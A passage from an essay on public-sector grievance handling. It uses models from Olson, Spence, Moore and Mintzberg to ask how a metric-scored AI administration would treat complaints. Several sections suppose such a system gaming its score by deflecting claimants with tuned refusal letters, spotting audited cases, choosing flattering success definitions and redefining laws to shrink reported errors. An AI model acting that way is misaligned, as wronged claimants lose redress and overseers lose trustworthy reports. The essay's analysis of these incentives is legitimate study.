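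For example, a firm with 1,000 customers could open a proper complaints line for $5,000 a year. The line is worth $9,000 to the customers, an average of $9 each, but only $2 to the marginal customer, who rarely uses the product. The firm can raise its price by only $2, which would bring in $2,000, so it doesn't open the line. The firm can also make the opposite mistake. If the marginal customer would pay $9 for a fashionable app but the average customer only $2, the firm spends $5,000 on an app that its customers value at $2,000 in total.

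If every customer is captive, no customer is marginal. Better service doesn't attract or keep buyers, and the firm can charge as much as the law allows without it. In that case *m* is zero, and the firm loses money on any improvement that costs money, as a water company does when a price cap is its only regulation.

Spence's result also implies that a regulator would need to know the average value *a*, which no market price reveals. A government has even less information, because nobody pays a separate price for a benefits helpline. Spence suggests that rate-of-return regulation, which ties a company's permitted profit to its capital, may have advantages when quality can vary. A company that earns more by investing more has less reason to skimp on pipes. Such regulation would probably do less to improve complaint handling, which mostly takes staff rather than capital.

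### The ruler as owner

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), by the American economist Mancur Olson, starts with a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. Olson thought the villager was half right. He compared a roving bandit, who robs a village and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who settles there and calls his theft taxation. The stationary bandit loses income if his victims stop planting, so he takes only part of the harvest and keeps other thieves away. In 1920s China, most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred his heavy taxes to the roving bandits he suppressed.

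How much such a ruler repairs depends on his share of the country's output. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call this an "encompassing" stake. In the notation of Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, a ruler who takes a share *T* of output *Y* spends on public goods *G* until

*∂Y/∂G = 1/T*

A ruler who receives 30 per cent of output stops spending when another dollar would add less than $3.33 to output. If taxes did not harm the economy, society would gain from further spending until another dollar added only $1.

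The same rule can determine which grievances the ruler fixes. Each grievance in the table costs 10 to fix. The last column replaces the ruler with a majority, using an example from Olson. The majority earns three-fifths of national income and takes another fifth in transfers, so its share is 80 per cent.

| Output lost to the grievance | Ruler's gain from fixing it (30%) | Majority's gain from fixing it (80%) |
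|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15, so he fixes it | 40, so it fixes it |
| 20 | 6, so he doesn't | 16, so it fixes it |
| 0, as with a humiliation | 0, so he doesn't | 0, so it doesn't |

An official who makes a widow beg for her pension in front of a queue wrongs her without reducing output, so in Azfar and McGuire's model neither voters nor a ruler who wants only revenue would spend anything to stop him. This is partly because Azfar and McGuire simplify by counting public goods only as inputs to production. Real voters may care about the widow for her own sake, but such a ruler would not.

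In Azfar and McGuire's model, a democratic local government with full power to tax and spend would choose to do nothing about what the ruler neglects. The ruler has already raised taxes to the point where a further increase brings him no more revenue. If he takes 30 per cent of output, each extra $1 that a council collects discourages enough work to cut output by about $3.33. Spending that $1 on the best repair the ruler has left undone adds about $3.33, so output ends up where it started and residents have lost the $1 they paid. AI rule would produce this result only if the system set taxes to maximize its own revenue. Where a parliament sets them lower, a council has room to make worthwhile repairs.

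The ruler's share also protects his subjects only if he expects to go on collecting it. Olson argues that a ruler who thinks only of the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. If a repair costs 10 and adds 20 to output in each of the next three years, a ruler with a 30 per cent share collects 18 and pays for it, but if he counts only the first year's 6, he doesn't. An AI system scored on each year's results would reject the repair even if it stayed in office for decades.

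A score can leave out too much of society as well as cover too short a period. Olson observes that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning power, so it has no reason to stop taking money for its members until each dollar they gain costs society at least $100. A benefits system scored on its own department's budget has a similar problem, because its score omits costs to the rest of the country. It would wrongly refuse a claim to save $10 even if the claimant's resulting illness cost the health service $500.

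Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) doubts that real dictators act like profit-maximizers, citing Stalin and Mao. Olson partly allows for this, since his ruler may spend the surplus on armies and prestige. The assumption of a single-minded maximizer might fit software better than dictators, because designers can specify what software should maximize. But it doesn't fit all software, since GPT-5.5 refused to lie for the company in the 2026 study of service agents.

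### The cheapest way to raise a score

AI rule need not seek revenue, and it need not resemble a lazy monopoly, which lets its critics leave to avoid their complaints. An optimizer may work hard to raise its score. Whether that helps people with grievances depends on whether redress or deflection takes fewer resources to raise the score.

Suppose an AI system runs a benefits office and is scored on cost and the number of open complaints. The office makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 10,000 are wrong, and 4,000 of the wrong ones lead to a complaint. Redress costs $200 per case, including the money owed, while sending automated replies until the claimant gives up costs $5. The system can bring open complaints to zero for $800,000 by redress or for $20,000 by deflection. Chinese officials graded on petition numbers faced much the same choice.

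A lazy office might leave some letters unanswered, while an optimizer could try a thousand versions of the refusal letter and keep the one that drew the fewest replies.

For captive claimants, the break-even condition needs one small addition, the cost *d* of deflecting someone. Deflection pays when

*r − d > qF*

In this example the system saves $195 per case, so deflection pays unless the expected penalty is larger than that. Better measurement can raise the penalty in several ways:

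| Measure | Why deflection stops paying | How the measure can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all decisions, including those that drew no complaint | An error costs the system as much when the claimant gives up as when she persists | The system recognizes sampled cases, or writes the only record of them |
| Audit of outcomes | Closing a case earns nothing if the claimant still hasn't received her money | People disagree about what counts as a good outcome |
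| Follow-up after a year or more | Debt or homelessness caused by a wrong refusal enters the score | People move or die, and the result may come after someone has replaced the system |

Sampling has the largest effect. Suppose an auditor checks 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions and finds 200 errors. Each stands for 50 in the whole caseload, so the auditor estimates 10,000 errors. If every estimated error costs the system the equivalent of $300, leaving an error in place and deflecting the claimant costs $305, while redress costs $200. This also gives the system a reason to look for the 6,000 people who never complained.

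The new score also gives the system a stronger reason to prevent errors. A $100,000 software repair that halved the error rate would prevent 2,000 complaints a year. Under the old score, the system would skip the repair because it could deflect those complaints for $10,000. Under the new score, the repair would save at least $1 million by preventing 5,000 errors that the system would otherwise have to redress.

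An outcome audit relies on Moore's (2016) distinction, in *Operational Management in the Public Sector (I)*, between an agency's outputs, such as closed complaints, and the outcomes they lead to, such as claimants keeping their flats. Outcomes partly depend on things the agency doesn't control. If rents rise by a fifth, more claimants will lose their homes however accurately the office pays them, so the auditor has to compare claimants with similar people rather than just count evictions.

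People can also disagree about an outcome when they agree on the facts. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg gives an example from Britain's National Health Service in *Managing Government, Governing Management* (1996). A surgeon transplanted livers into ten patients, of whom eight survived. One survivor's earlier cancer returned, another needed a second transplant, and only three of the others resumed normal working lives. The surgeon put his success rate at eight in ten, an immunologist said seven, a hospital administrator said six, and the nurses, who considered the patients' quality of life, said three. The surgeon was prepared to count livers instead of people and claim nine in eleven if the second transplant worked. An AI system that could choose its own definition of success would have reason to choose the surgeon's, because it gives the highest rate.

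### Compelled payment and compelled obedience

Even a monopolist's customers can usually buy less. A household that finds its electricity too expensive can turn down the heating, and the company loses revenue. A taxpayer who thinks the benefits office is badly run must still pay for it in full, and the state can take the money if she doesn't.

The state also uses its authority over people, which firms don't have. Moore (2014), in *Public Value Accounting*, counts this as a cost alongside money because it reduces people's freedom. Budgets seldom record it. When a benefits office tells claimants to supply six documents instead of looking up the facts itself, it saves staff time but uses claimants' time, and those who don't comply risk losing the benefit. A firm that demands too much of its customers loses business, at least if they have alternatives. If an AI system were scored on public spending,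 its score would leave out the burden of these demands.

The AI system's designers could penalize it for using authority, for instance for each hour of claimants' time it takes up. That would work for paperwork but poorly for an order to leave the country or the removal of a child. Moore notes that courts exist partly to decide when the state may use its authority at all, which is a different question from whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

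### A supplier that writes the rules

A government can often change the law so that it no longer owes someone money, whereas a water company that owes a customer £75 for an interrupted supply can't. Suppose 10,000 people are wrongly refused a benefit, and 8,000 of them have the same kind of illness. If the government redefines disability to exclude that illness, future refusals of people like those 8,000 will be correct. An outcome audit based on the law would then record fewer wrongful refusals, although nobody had received any more money.

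The state can also decide who belongs in the count. If it removed those 8,000 people from the scheme, the measured error rate would fall from 10 per cent (10,000 of 100,000) to about 2 per cent (2,000 of 92,000). Firms change their definitions too, but a regulated company needs its regulator to accept the change. When the same AI system recommends the law, applies it and reports the results, changing the definition may be its easiest way to improve the reported error rate. The auditor's sample, which worked well against deflection, won't catch this unless the auditor tests the results against a standard that the system can't rewrite.

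Unlike a deflected claimant, someone whom a new law excludes has no claim in law, only an argument that the law is wrong.

### Grievances that conflict

A firm can often satisfy one customer without harming another. Refunding one buyer for a faulty kettle, for example, takes nothing from the next. Public decisions often help one person at another's expense. Mintzberg retells a story by the business writer Tom Peters, who wanted city hall to handle his application to enlarge his house as quickly as a business would. Mintzberg asks who the customer would be if the neighbour were the one applying. City hall cannot satisfy both an applicant who wants to build and a neighbour who objects because the extension would block sunlight from the garden.

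A system that maximizes total satisfaction would decide a planning application for an extension by adding up the changes in people's scores. If the extension makes the applicant 6 points happier and three neighbours 1 point less happy each, the total rises by 3 and the system approves it. With seven such neighbours, it would refuse. Under planning law, the decision depends instead on what an owner may build and what a neighbour must put up with. The answer may depend on how many people the extension affects, but it shouldn't depend on how sensitive they are or how readily they fill in surveys.

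Adding up people's reported unhappiness also gives them a reason to exaggerate. If a neighbour objects to an extension and expects the system to count her unhappiness, she does better to report 10 points than 1. A shop can at least see later whether a customer who threatened to leave did so, but a neighbour who says an extension would ruin her life doesn't have to move away to support her claim.

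### People served against their will

Moore calls people on whom the state imposes duties "obligatees", such as a driver fined for speeding or a factory owner who must install a filter. Moore thinks it would be foolish to suppose that the state imposes these duties to please them. High ratings from restaurant owners could mean that an inspector is courteous and fair, or that the inspector ignores health violations.

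*Keeping It Public* (Jos and Tompkins, 2009) examines other public relationships that aren't sales, such as those between guardian and ward and between regulator and subject. Many of the expectations attached to them exist to protect vulnerable people from tactics an ordinary seller might use. For example, a guardian who treated a confused elderly woman as a customer might sell her whatever she asked for.

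But obligatees can have valid grievances. A father whom social workers wrongly suspect of harming his child has a stronger claim to redress than most people with a late bill. An agency that expects complaints from everyone it investigates may find it easy to dismiss his. Leaving obligatees out of the satisfaction score would remove the incentive to be lenient with restaurants, but also any incentive to listen to him. A better measure would be based on whether the agency had the facts right and followed a fair procedure, and would not rely only on answers from the people it investigated.

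### Owners and authors of the law

Mintzberg says each person relates to the state as a customer, a client, a citizen and a subject. A client receives a professional service such as education, a citizen has rights, and a subject has obligations. *Reinventing Government or Reinventing Ourselves* goes further and treats citizens as the owners of government, whereas Olson's villager saw the king as the owner.

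A bank's customer who dislikes an overdraft fee can ask for her money back. A shareholder can ask why the bank charges the fee, vote on who runs the bank and sometimes force a change of policy. A citizen who objects to a benefit rule is often complaining as an owner, like the shareholder, and may not receive the benefit herself. If an AI service desk looks up her file, finds no claim and closes the case, it has handled her competently as a customer but ignored her complaint about the rule.

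The comparison with shareholders is limited, because a shareholder who despairs of the company can sell her shares, and one with more shares has more votes. Most people never take part in writing a law, so citizens are its authors only in a modest sense. They choose the people who make the laws, can argue with them in public and can stand against them in elections. This is part of why a person who loses the argument may still have reason to obey. A system that maximized satisfaction perfectly would not give her that reason, even if it gave her what she wanted or the average of what everybody wanted.

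### The defence of customer thinking

Supporters of treating citizens as customers know that most citizens can't shop around. The White House's *Putting Customers First* (1993), part of Vice President Al Gore's review of the federal government, gives this as a reason to treat them as customers. Veterans and pensioners have to deal with monopoly agencies, and monopolies tend to neglect their customers. So agencies should ask people what they need, publish standards and provide redress when they fall short.

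Some of the promises were concrete. The IRS, the American tax agency, promised to cancel penalties that resulted from its own wrong advice, which is redress in the full sense. Four years earlier, auditors had found that its staff gave one caller in three a wrong answer. Social Security promised that callers would reach its toll-free number on the first attempt. In fiscal 2025, 25 million calls ended without service, which suggests that a published standard achieves little by itself.

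The best-known version of the idea, *Reinventing Government* (1992) by the journalist David Osborne and the former city manager Ted Gaebler, relied more on choice. It made good service depend on customers being able to choose, according to The American Prospect's *Can Markets Govern* (1994). That approach offers least to citizens who cannot go elsewhere. The White House review proposed competition where feasible, but for the remaining monopolies it relied on surveys, published standards and incentives for staff. It recommended that agencies use improvements in customer satisfaction as a primary criterion when judging managers and front-line employees. A metric-driven AI administration would take this proposal much further and would have far more power to influence the survey answers.

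Critics and defenders also disagree about how much of government the customer model covers. Mintzberg suggests reading through a government telephone directory, where few activities fit the pure customer category. The public administration scholar John Clayton Thomas thinks people are customers, citizens and partners at different times, but that most of their contact with government is as customers (summarized in IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2014). Both can be right, because Mintzberg counts activities and Thomas counts contacts. A pensions helpline takes up one line of the directory but receives millions of calls, far more than the public makes to a defence ministry that takes up many pages.

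The defence therefore succeeds for many everyday dealings. Someone who has spent a month chasing a tax refund would be glad of the service that a good bank gives. Mintzberg replies that officials can treat people decently without calling them customers, and that businesses have not always treated their own customers decently, since American carmakers once built cars to wear out.

### Three test grievances

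A late payment, an unjust law and a minority's claim that the majority dislikes make different demands on whoever receives the complaint. The models would handle them as follows:

| Grievance | Monopolist with captive customers | Ruler who takes 30% of output | Regulated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | Ignores it | Fixes it if the delay costs enough output | Pays, with compensation if a service standard covers it |
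| Unjust law | Has no reason to seek a change | Changes it if it costs enough output | Applies it |
| Minority's claim | Ignores both the claim and the dislike | Grants it if that pays, whatever the majority thinks | Grants it if the duty to serve covers it |

The utility model works best for grievances like that of a pensioner whose $600 payment arrives six weeks late. The law specifies what the agency owes her and when, so an auditor can compare the due date with the date on her bank statement. The ruler is less reliable here, because a retired woman's hardship may not reduce output. An AI administration could handle such cases very well, because software can check every payment, and deflecting complaints does not improve the score if it counts late payments whether or not anyone complains.

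The second grievance arises when the agency makes no mistake. Suppose a law stops a benefit for anyone who spends more than three weeks a year abroad, and a woman loses hers after nursing her dying mother in another country. The system has applied the law correctly, and an auditor will agree. A water regulator couldn't help a customer in a similar position, since its job is to enforce existing rules. Only a legislature that changes the law, or a court that can strike it down, can put this right.

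An AI administration could still help the woman complaining about the three-week rule. It could detect that the rule had caught 900 people who were caring for relatives and report this to parliament, which might never have heard of them otherwise. But a system scored on complaints would have an incentive to file her letter as a request for information and reply with a clear explanation of the rule. If the system also made the law, she would be complaining to the rule's author. Olson says autocrats can overrule any judge. If the same were true of the system, even a promise to review such laws fairly would last only as long as keeping it served the system's objective.

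For the minority's claim, imagine a small religious group, 2 per cent of a town, that applies to open a prayer house on a site where the law allows one. Permission would raise each member's satisfaction by 5 points. Sixty per cent of residents dislike the idea and would each lose 0.3 points. The town's average satisfaction would change by

*0.02 × 5 − 0.60 × 0.3 = −0.08*

so a system that maximized it would refuse. The usual reason for deflection is that redress costs money, but here redress would lower the score even if it were free. Better surveys would make matters worse. A random sample that includes people who never complain, the best remedy for the late payment, would measure the majority's mild dislike more accurately.

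The cruder models do better in some respects. A monopolist whose customers can't go elsewhere has no commercial reason to indulge their prejudices. A utility with a duty to serve would have to connect the prayer house to the water mains whatever the neighbours thought.

Majority rule offers less protection than McGuire and Olson's result might suggest. They prove that a majority with a large enough share of the country's earnings will redistribute no income to itself and will treat the people outside it as well as it treats its own members. But the proof assumes that the majority cares only about income. A majority willing to give up a little income to keep the prayer house out can vote to do so.

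Moore's account has a related difficulty. He makes the public, acting through democratic politics, the judge of what is valuable, and the public may not value the prayer house. He answers that people also judge a government by whether it treats individuals fairly and respects their rights. A court can apply that standard without asking how many residents object. Designers could build it into an AI system as a constraint on what the system maximizes, but somebody has to decide which claims count as rights. If the system also makes the law, it would rule on claims that lower its own score.
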